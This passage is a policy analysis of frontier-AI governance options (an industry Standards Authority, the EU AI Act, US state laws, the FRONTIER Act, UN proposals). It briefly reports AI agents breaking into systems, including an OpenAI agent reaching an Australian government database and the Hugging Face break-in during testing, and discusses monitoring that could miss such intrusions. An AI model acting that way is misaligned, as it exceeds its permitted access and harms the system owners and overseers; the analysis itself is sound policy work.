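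The group had discussed people for the leading posts, including Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden. The possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. His expertise is not in doubt, but appointing him would link OpenAI, one of the founders, to the Authority's scientific work from the start.

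No announcement of the Authority's launch had appeared by 4 December, and a news aggregator's claim that it has already launched conflicts with The Information's timetable. CNA's account of the White House Accord meeting on 3 December does not mention the Authority, although the accord covers some of the same issues. Its signatories promised to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They may also have to choose their external auditors before the Authority exists to certify any.

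### What the existing industry bodies do

Developers already have places to work on standards together. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on frontier safety and shared standards. According to 李, a person who had been involved in the Forum's work doubted that another body would solve the problem, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution.

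OpenAI has since helped to found the Appia Foundation, housed at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can use. Suppose one company trains a model, another runs it in its data centre, and a hospital builds a service on top. If assessors check each layer against compatible criteria, the hospital can rely on their findings about the model and the data centre instead of repeating those checks.

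Appia can do this useful work without any power to punish, which leaves the Authority with a narrower reason to exist. If the Authority only publishes good practice, it will largely duplicate the Forum and Appia. It has promised to add the certification of auditors and perhaps its own testing, and these would matter most if a bad result had consequences.

### What disappears without a statute and a supervisor

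Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has yet set out the Authority's enforcement powers. The Authority could still do some of what FINRA does: write rules, hire examiners, and sign contracts with its members that open their records and commit them to pay fines.

Membership in a body founded and funded by developers would not be compulsory, so a developer could refuse to join or leave over a new rule it disliked. Meta is the obvious candidate to stay out, since Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The working group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments.

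Expulsion would also be a much weaker penalty for an AI developer than for a broker. An expelled broker has to stop trading with the public, but an expelled developer could go on selling the same model to the same customers. Losing the seal of approval would hurt only if customers, insurers or governments required one. Fines would depend on contracts, so the Authority might have to sue to collect them from a company that helps pay its staff. It could demand evidence from members that had agreed to provide it, but could not compel testimony from a former employee who had signed nothing. The mandatory phase of Hassabis's plan, in which a model that fails cannot go on sale in the United States, needs a law, and a private body could not impose an equivalent ban.

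Having no equivalent of the SEC would affect the public more than the companies. A developer that felt unfairly treated could still go to arbitration or sue under its contract. But if the Authority wrote a rule that was too weak, no official could send it back the way the SEC can send back FINRA's rules. Members could threaten to leave over a strict rule, but outsiders would have no comparable leverage over a weak one.

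### Why start without Congress

Supporters can accept all of this and still argue that there are few alternatives. The White House has shelved its draft order, and Congress had made little progress before the November elections. CAISI lost another director in July, when Chris Fall resigned after about three months. Hassabis called the improvised restrictions of June "a bit of a wake-up call", and he had hoped to have his standards body running by the end of the year. Three companies can sign an agreement much faster than a legislature can pass a law. They also build many of the most capable models, so even a voluntary scheme would cover much of the danger.

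Developers know how to draw out a model's full abilities, which an inexperienced tester can easily underestimate. Tests can also go out of date quickly. One that separated safe models from dangerous ones in January may be useless by June because new models all pass it or all fail it. A body that revises its tests each quarter can keep up, while a regulator that must consult the public on each change will find it hard. Industry money can also pay for salaries and computing that a government office often can't afford.

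The most persuasive version of the argument is that the private body could serve as a trial version of a public one. If the Authority spent a year using an incident form and certifying auditors, legislators could adopt whatever had worked. Hassabis imagined the change from voluntary to mandatory happening this way. Kahn, who doubts that FINRA is the best model, concludes that it "might be the closest thing we are going to get" under this administration.

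The risk is that legislators see a working body and decide they no longer need a law. The White House told the companies to agree first, which could be a step towards federal backing or a way to postpone the question. Hassabis's framework at least included a mandatory stage, though it set no date. The reported plan for the Authority has no mandatory stage, so its supporters need to explain what would prompt the government to get involved again.

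### Gadinis's case for keeping the president out

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) sees an advantage in keeping the government at a distance. He begins with the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which by his account left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. The president could therefore fire the head of any new AI regulator at will, and could use that power to get a favoured company's model released or a critic's model blocked.

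This also weakens the FINRA model, since the SEC is one of those agencies. Gadinis describes the Treasury's plan as a FINRA for AI that reports to a Treasury official, while Eastland and Cook say it would report to the SEC. In Gadinis's view of the law, the president could dismiss the responsible officials in either case.

He thinks developers have already built most of what a regulator would ask for. They publish safety frameworks, and outside evaluators test some models before release. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. What is missing, he argues, is a written standard from an independent board and auditors who verify that each lab followed it. (He goes too far when he says the EU's AI Act copied the companies' own regime almost intact. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the first developer published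 a safety framework.)

His model is accounting, where the profession's own bodies set up an international committee in 1973 to write standards. For about 25 years the committee was, in his word, "a club". Then the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it reformed. From 2001 the members of a new board worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto, but only over who sits on the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

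The example shows that a private board can write rules the world follows without taking orders from a president. But the board depended on governments. The club reformed because a regulator withheld something it wanted, and companies follow the standards because national laws require them to. A president who controls the SEC could still pressure such a board by threatening to withdraw recognition, though that is slower and more visible than firing an official.

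The Authority, as reported, looks more like the accounting club of 1973. Its founders are choosing its leaders and would fund it, and no regulator has yet demanded reform as a condition of recognizing it. Gadinis gives a good reason to prefer an independent private board to an agency under presidential control, but much less reason to trust a board that the companies control. Accounting took 28 years to move from that kind of board to an independent one.

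### Incumbents and antitrust

Competitors fear that a developer-run body would protect its founders. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs on 13 September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. 李 reports that some in the industry also worry that the Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers.

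Hassabis has a partial answer, because his framework exempts every model below the frontier and so would cost a small startup nothing. But a challenger that caught up would have to pass tests its rivals helped design and hand its unreleased model to a body those rivals fund. It would need firm guarantees that they would learn nothing about the model. Standards written for developers who can monitor users or withdraw a faulty model would also exclude open models, even without naming them. If models had to pass the tests to be sold in the United States, American incumbents would also gain some protection from cheaper Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, whether or not those models were dangerous.

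The same facts create an antitrust problem, because American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Ordinary standard-setting is usually lawful. Rivals may agree on how to measure a model's hacking skill, for example, since a common measure helps buyers and leaves each company free to compete. A 2004 law also limits the damages a standards organisation can face if it notifies the government and its procedures are open, balanced and subject to appeal. That limit does not cover the participating companies, and an invitation-only body might not qualify.

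Supervision by the SEC helps protect FINRA from antitrust law in a way that a private body could not replace. In 1963, in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange*, the Supreme Court ruled against an exchange that had made its members cut their telephone lines to two outside dealers without giving a reason. The SEC had no power to review that decision, and the Court applied antitrust law. Twelve years later, in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange*, the Court let exchanges fix brokers' commissions, which would normally be illegal price-fixing, because Congress had put those rates under the SEC's active supervision. An unsupervised Authority that expelled a member or refused to certify a rival's auditor would be closer to the exchange in *Silver*.

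A coordinated slowdown carries the most legal risk. Competitors who agree to release products later, or to develop them more slowly, are restricting output, and good motives may not protect them from liability. In 1978 a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the claim that competition itself was dangerous and said that such arguments belonged before Congress. AI developers could try to distinguish their case by pointing to a specific hazard and a temporary, narrowly drawn pause, but they could not count on winning.

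The companies could reduce the antitrust risk by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The letter would not stop a rival such as Cohere from suing. Only Congress could securely protect a coordinated slowdown, and it would presumably want a public supervisor in return.

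## The case for binding law and government-approved auditors

Unlike a private standards body, a legislature can make membership compulsory, require a company to open its records and fine one that refuses. People who want public regulators to lead would have elected lawmakers set the duties and public bodies approve the auditors. Developers would advise on technical detail but not decide how strict the rules are. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) take roughly this view in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. They want certified outside groups to audit developers against standards that industry and civil society both help to write, with criminal and civil penalties for serious breaches. They would prefer international rules but think agreement is years away, so they want Congress to act first.

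The argument is partly about legitimacy. Somebody has to decide how much risk of a mass-casualty attack is acceptable in exchange for a more useful model. If a developer decides, the people who would bear the risk have no say. Legislators may decide badly, but voters can remove them. Laws also bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary scheme.

In Europe, officials can examine a model themselves, while American lawmakers have mostly preferred private auditors. Congress is considering a bill under which the government would license some of them.

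### How the European Union regulates general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, since 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models are exempt from some of the paperwork.

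Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the provider then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Beier and MacCarthy call thresholds of this kind arbitrary because they measure computing power instead of danger. Their criticism is partly fair, but a provider can argue that its model is safer than its size suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach.

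The Act leaves open what counts as adequate testing, and a code of practice fills much of that gap. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including Bengio, to draft it. The process had nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society and ran from autumn 2024 to publication in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, sends the AI Office a report on each new model and reports incidents by set deadlines. These range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The developer must also bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when it has searched and found nobody suitable. Because the developer picks these evaluators, Europe doesn't have government-approved auditors for frontier models in the American sense.

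OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the law. It has to show by other means that it meets the same duties, and can expect more questions about how it does so.

The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. If it suspected that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it would normally begin by demanding documents. If these were not enough, it could evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, using the model's interface or source code. It could then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher,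 and the provider can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

These powers were only four months old in early December, too new to judge by their results. In its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission took almost two years to fine X. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to demand evidence may matter sooner than its power to fine, since a developer that knows officials can ask for its test results has a reason to run the tests properly.

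### What the American states have enacted

California acted first when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, as Nolan reported in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the law does not require an outside audit, so the state depends heavily on what companies and their employees disclose.

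New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. With SB 315, Illinois then became the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with its safeguards, but these begin only in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

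California returned to the subject in September 2026 with two laws about auditors. SB 813 sets up a process for the state to recognise independent verification organisations, which must have expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework under California's Government Operations Agency, in force from 1 January (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

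SB 813 gives California approved assessors but doesn't oblige any developer to hire one, so a company that expects a bad assessment can decline. An earlier version would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The signed law instead has working groups collect views on what the standards should be.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

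The federal FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed verifiers. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Developers would take on more duties as they grow, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

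| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties added at this level | Compulsory outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours | None |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the Commerce Department | Annual audit by a competent third party with no financial interest in the developer |
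| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Give the verifier access and respond to its findings | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, with a report at least every six months |

In the annual audit, the auditor checks only whether the developer did what it promised in its framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The verifier who carries out the licensed assessment judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models that the developer uses only internally.

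However, under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level when a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A model that promised great advances in medicine could pass despite a substantial risk of disaster, and two honest verifiers could reach different conclusions from the same test results. Congress would have written the test but left the hardest judgement to a private organisation and the official who licensed it. This is a serious weakness if the aim is for elected people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

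King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, sees the same feature as a strength because assessment methods can improve without a new statute when the bill licenses people to judge adequacy and leaves detailed technical standards out of the law. The licensing official, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, would have to find every part of a verifier's plan adequate before granting a licence. The under secretary would also have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the fault and the developer had ignored the remedy. Since the bill shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, the threat of losing the licence would be their main reason to be careful.

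Suppose a verifier finds that a developer's monitoring would miss an agent breaking into an outside server. The report goes to the under secretary and the company at the same time. The company has 14 days to say what it will do, and the verifier has another seven days to judge whether its response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a version with sensitive details removed. The company could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for refusing access, misleading the government, or breaking its own framework.

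The bill as introduced is much weaker when the company follows all these steps but doesn't fix the fault. Section 5, on verification, sets no fine for ignoring the verifier's advice, so the company would face bad publicity but not necessarily a penalty. The under secretary's regulations might still require the company to fix the fault in some circumstances.

If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the finding to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require new findings. If the company asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order there, and courts could review it. Defying the order could cost the company $10 million per violation per day.

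This would be a clear improvement on the June directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The bill would make such orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and each order would have to include the reasons for it and the conditions for lifting it. The bill would not remove presidential influence, which is Gadinis's objection to a new regulator, because the secretary of commerce answers to the president and would appoint the under secretary. An administration could also bypass the new law by citing some other reason for an export control, so Beier and MacCarthy want Congress to hold such controls to the same rules.

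None of this was law on 4 December. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach the House floor in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. Her outline of 19 November would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, which closes the gap in section 5. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Unless Congress passes the bill before the new members take their seats in January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

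### Testing by invitation

Federal testing is voluntary for now, since Trump's executive order of 2 June only invites developers to submit models. Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), published on 15 July, describes work on a federal framework for testing models' cyber capabilities, with standards and timelines that the administration hoped to have ready by early August. The government had already begun testing models before it finished deciding how to test them.

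CAISI, which does much of this testing, is not established in statute. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed and refocused it in 2025. According to the Washington Examiner, the June discussion draft would have written CAISI into law and had it license the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act gives the licensing to the under secretary instead. CAISI can examine what a developer agrees to show it, and its findings are not binding.

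Even so, the arrangement has produced results. In 2025 its testers found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the system. OpenAI fixed them within a business day of the report, without anyone having to threaten a fine. A developer may well share more with testers who want to help than with inspectors collecting evidence against it.

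That works when the tester and the company want the same thing, as they usually do with a software flaw. It is less dependable when a finding would delay a profitable launch or embarrass the company, because the company can hand over less, or hand it over too late to matter. Legislators could keep the cooperative tests and make access compulsory only in these harder cases, but they would need to give somebody the power to determine which cases qualify.

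### Whether public bodies can keep up

Governments have trouble hiring people who understand frontier models well enough to challenge the companies that build them. CAISI's turnover this year shows how quickly an office can lose its leadership. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also worked on research, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act. The Commission can borrow outside experts, and the FRONTIER Act would let verifiers subcontract specialised tests. Neither measure adds many specialists, and most existing ones have worked for a developer or might want to. The bill's sponsors evidently anticipated a shortage, because the bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether there are enough independent verifiers.

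The more common complaint is that binding law is slow. The European law took more than three years, and the code that followed took about ten months to write. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year to hire a verifier once the first suitable one was licensed. Even if everything went to schedule, they could still be without a verifier until 18 months after enactment.

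Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, replies that verifiers competing for work can improve their methods faster than a legislature can amend a statute. That may be true, but competition could also favour the verifier that developers find easiest to satisfy. Better methods also don't help when legislators define the duty itself badly. For example, the under secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold but not lower it, even if more efficient training produced dangerous models below the threshold.

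The AI Kill Switch Act has a more immediate version of this problem. Two House members introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, but only if the incident happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model, so on a natural reading the bill would not cover it. The bill was still in committee in late November, and its sponsor wanted a vote before the end of the year.

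### Why OpenAI and Anthropic support these laws

OpenAI has changed its position on state regulation. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed, and argued that the federal government should handle frontier safety. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, Lehane asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. By July 2026 he was praising "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress can later adopt, but he still wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

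Two months later OpenAI endorsed both SB 813 and AB 1405. Lehane acknowledged that the company had not previously supported some of the bills on its September list, and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. He also said OpenAI had supported laws including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and both companies backed the Illinois audit law.

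On a generous reading, the companies mean what they say. Their own agents had broken into other people's systems, and their newest models alarmed them. A law that binds everyone also keeps rivals from undercutting a careful developer. The burden is real, too, since the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would almost certainly fall on OpenAI. SB 813 even goes further than Lehane said in July that states should go.

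Sceptics can point to the industry's influence on the laws. Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, told Broadband Breakfast that OpenAI and Anthropic had helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation before it passed. She expects less industry resistance to a federal law built on the same requirements. On this reading, the companies accept disclosure and audit requirements they find tolerable, spread them from state to state, and then ask Congress to make them the national limit. Lehane's July article warned that the states risked "policy creep" without discipline about a few core elements, though a state legislator might see the same changes as learning from experience.

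Both readings fit most of the evidence, and both motives could be at work. The companies have accepted publication, incident reports and audits. They have been more cautious about letting anyone else stop a release, and OpenAI's June blueprint would deny CAISI that power. The most striking endorsement is of SB 813, which is voluntary. The companies' response to Trahan's rewritten bill should reveal more about their motives, since the bill would add orders to correct safeguards and leave states free to be stricter.

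### One federal rule or many state ones

The main obstacle to a federal law has been disagreement over whether states can set stricter rules. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of that ban. The July bill is narrower, but it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

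Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that companies need one standard they can follow in every state. Different definitions of the same product create uncertainty, and small firms find it hardest to absorb the cost, he said at a debate that Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His point about small firms matters less for frontier safety laws, which mostly exempt them. But a large developer that must report one incident in several formats, under several definitions, has to divert safety staff to paperwork.

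Trahan's November outline would replace the ban with a federal floor that would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. But it can be hard to tell which of two laws is more protective. A Utah bill that died this year would have given developers 15 days to report a safety incident, while the FRONTIER Act usually allows 72 hours. The Utah bill would also have required some chatbot providers to publish child protection plans. Courts would probably have to compare such laws duty by duty, which could take years.

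In February, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to that bill, although a fellow Republican had written it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A presidential order of December 2025 had already created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of public regulation therefore can't assume that the national government will be stricter than the states, or that it will leave state laws alone.

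### How one market's rules travel

A domestic law can still shape conduct abroad. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they trained it. Training a separate model for Europe would be extremely expensive, so a developer that tests its model for dangerous biology knowledge to comply with the Act has usually tested the same model that Americans and Indians will use. Once the developer has written a safety framework and an incident procedure, it may cost little more to use them worldwide. Lehane relied on this logic in 2025 when he asked Newsom to let a European code count towards compliance in California.

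The FRONTIER Act could have a larger effect because it would cover training and internal use, giving US regulators authority over a model months before any customer sees it. Foreign governments could use the audits or ask for equivalent ones without first negotiating a treaty.

The EU's influence weakens when a company can do without the European market or treat it separately. In 2024 Meta declined to release a model that could process images in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Developers can also switch off features in one region only. A Chinese developer that sells mainly at home loses little by ignoring EU rules, and once an open model is online, anyone can download it from a server outside the EU. The US government can also push back. In 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

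Controlling market access gives regulators the least power over models that are never put on the market. The European duties apply mainly to models that a provider makes available or builds into a product. They are much less certain to apply to a model that stays inside a laboratory, like the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack.

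## The case for an intergovernmental agency

On 23 September, the day the Security Council discussed frontier AI, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A government review later found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data. OpenAI was still testing the system, so Australia could not have protected itself by regulating what the company sold there. It could examine its own database but had no standing right to inspect OpenAI, an American company.

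Supporters of an intergovernmental agency argue that it would give countries affected by AI a vote on the standards and access to the evidence. It might also make inspections possible in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Neither would let the other's officials into its laboratories, but both might accept inspectors from an agency they belonged to.

### What the September call asks for

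Two days earlier, Albanese and other leaders had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

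The call is less firm than some accounts suggest. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the safety measures as binding, and IPS Journal refers to mandatory risk assessments and an agency to oversee frontier AI. But the text never uses the word "binding", and it addresses the demand for mandatory testing to the companies without saying which government would compel them. It also creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into laboratories or only recognising evaluations that others carried out.

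Reports also differ on how many countries signed. The Finnish presidency's launch announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries, which matches the published list. There are more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the Dutch government's version counts 21 countries plus the Commission, perhaps because the list has 21 national leaders. The call remains open, and by late October more than 30 political leaders had endorsed it.

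The two organisers left the form of the institution open. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, personally prefers a new UN body like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, but he did not want the initiative to fail because of distrust of the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, made the same nuclear comparison in News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but he sees the G7 and G20 as more focused forums for advancing the discussion. He hoped Britain would take it up during its G20 presidency. Britain, France, Italy and Poland had not signed. The organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown, which probably made signing easier.

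Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, offered a more definite plan by proposing a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. Biometric Update reports that he pointed to the International Telecommunication Union as a model for technical standards and to the IAEA as a model for verification, and that he wanted to begin with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reports. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the General Assembly to start negotiations.

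Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed a smaller declaration, the Paris call of 9 November, with ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when things go wrong. However, Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

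### Pooling markets

The September call gives an unwilling developer no reason to comply. In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) suggest that middle powers create one by making access to their combined markets conditional on testing before deployment and independent audits. Middle powers are countries with substantial economies and diplomatic influence that cannot individually match the United States or China. LaForge and Orr name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states as possible participants. These governments could also share testing facilities and an incident-monitoring system, and agree on red lines for frontier development before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

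Each government could impose the condition under its own law, so the plan does not require an American signature. A developer might give up one country's customers, but giving up India, Japan and the EU together would be much harder. The condition could also extend beyond the product on sale. If buyers insisted on an audit of the whole company, including its internal tests, they could learn about systems like the one that reached the Australian database.

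But the coalition doesn't exist yet. India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil were not among the September signatories. Carrying out the threat would also deprive the coalition's own hospitals and companies of some of the best models, and a developer that knew this might wait for the first government to give in. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that at a meeting of AI policy specialists in Ottawa in June, one adviser said that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition with more bargaining power.

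Others would give these countries a different priority. Brookings says a joint effort is crucial but should stay modest, preserving enough capacity, choice and bargaining power to keep dependence from becoming subordination. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, urges AI safety advocates to shift their focus from global governance to these countries' national interests. The two aims overlap, because a country with its own evaluators, computing power and tolerable alternative models could more easily refuse an unsafe American model. Investing in national capacity may therefore be the first step towards making LaForge and Orr's threat believable.

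### What the United Nations has now

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September, compared with five speeches four years earlier. The UN's existing institutions can inform and convene governments, but none can inspect a developer.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the most developed. The UN General Assembly established it in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had chosen them from more than 2,600 candidates (Shorouk News, *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*). The Panel must produce an annual report analysing existing research (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026). It can also respond to events, and in September it published an account of the Hugging Face attack. Its work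 gives governments with few specialists a shared account of the evidence. But the Panel cannot require companies to hand over models or logs, and its reports do not prescribe policy. Guterres has had to urge the frontier laboratories to engage with it.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting where governments and others discuss rules, and its next session is due in May 2027. It can reveal where national approaches conflict, but it cannot oblige any country to change its law. In its statement to the Dialogue, the EU asked the co-chairs for a summary of "both converging and diverging views", according to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*. The EU also wanted trust to rest on audits and certification as well as companies' own assessments. The Dialogue can recommend audits and certification but cannot carry them out.

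The General Assembly meeting on 15 December has even less formal power. It is an informal plenary meant to build political support before the May session, so it will adopt no resolution. At a formal meeting, the Assembly could vote to open treaty negotiations, and no country could veto this. But any resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the Assembly's other resolutions about AI are only recommendations.

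Members disagree even over recommendations. The Assembly appointed the Panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, but in late November its economic committee approved a Russian draft supporting the Panel and the Dialogue by only 79 votes to 57. Russia's mission counted 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, gives 47. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that China, India and Brazil voted for the draft. The United States and the EU objected. The draft also calls for wider access to AI technology and warns against a few companies and states monopolising it. The full Assembly will vote in December.

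The EU had welcomed the Panel in February, so it was hardly objecting to scientific advice. Western governments particularly resisted the draft's language on sharing technology, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). A universal agency would face the same disagreement, because many members would want access to the technology in return for supporting controls on it.

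### China's offer and the talks with Washington

China presents itself as the supporter of UN-led governance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that opposing global governance helped "some major powers" keep their lead through monopoly and digital hegemony. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries access AI, backed by 140 countries, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026).

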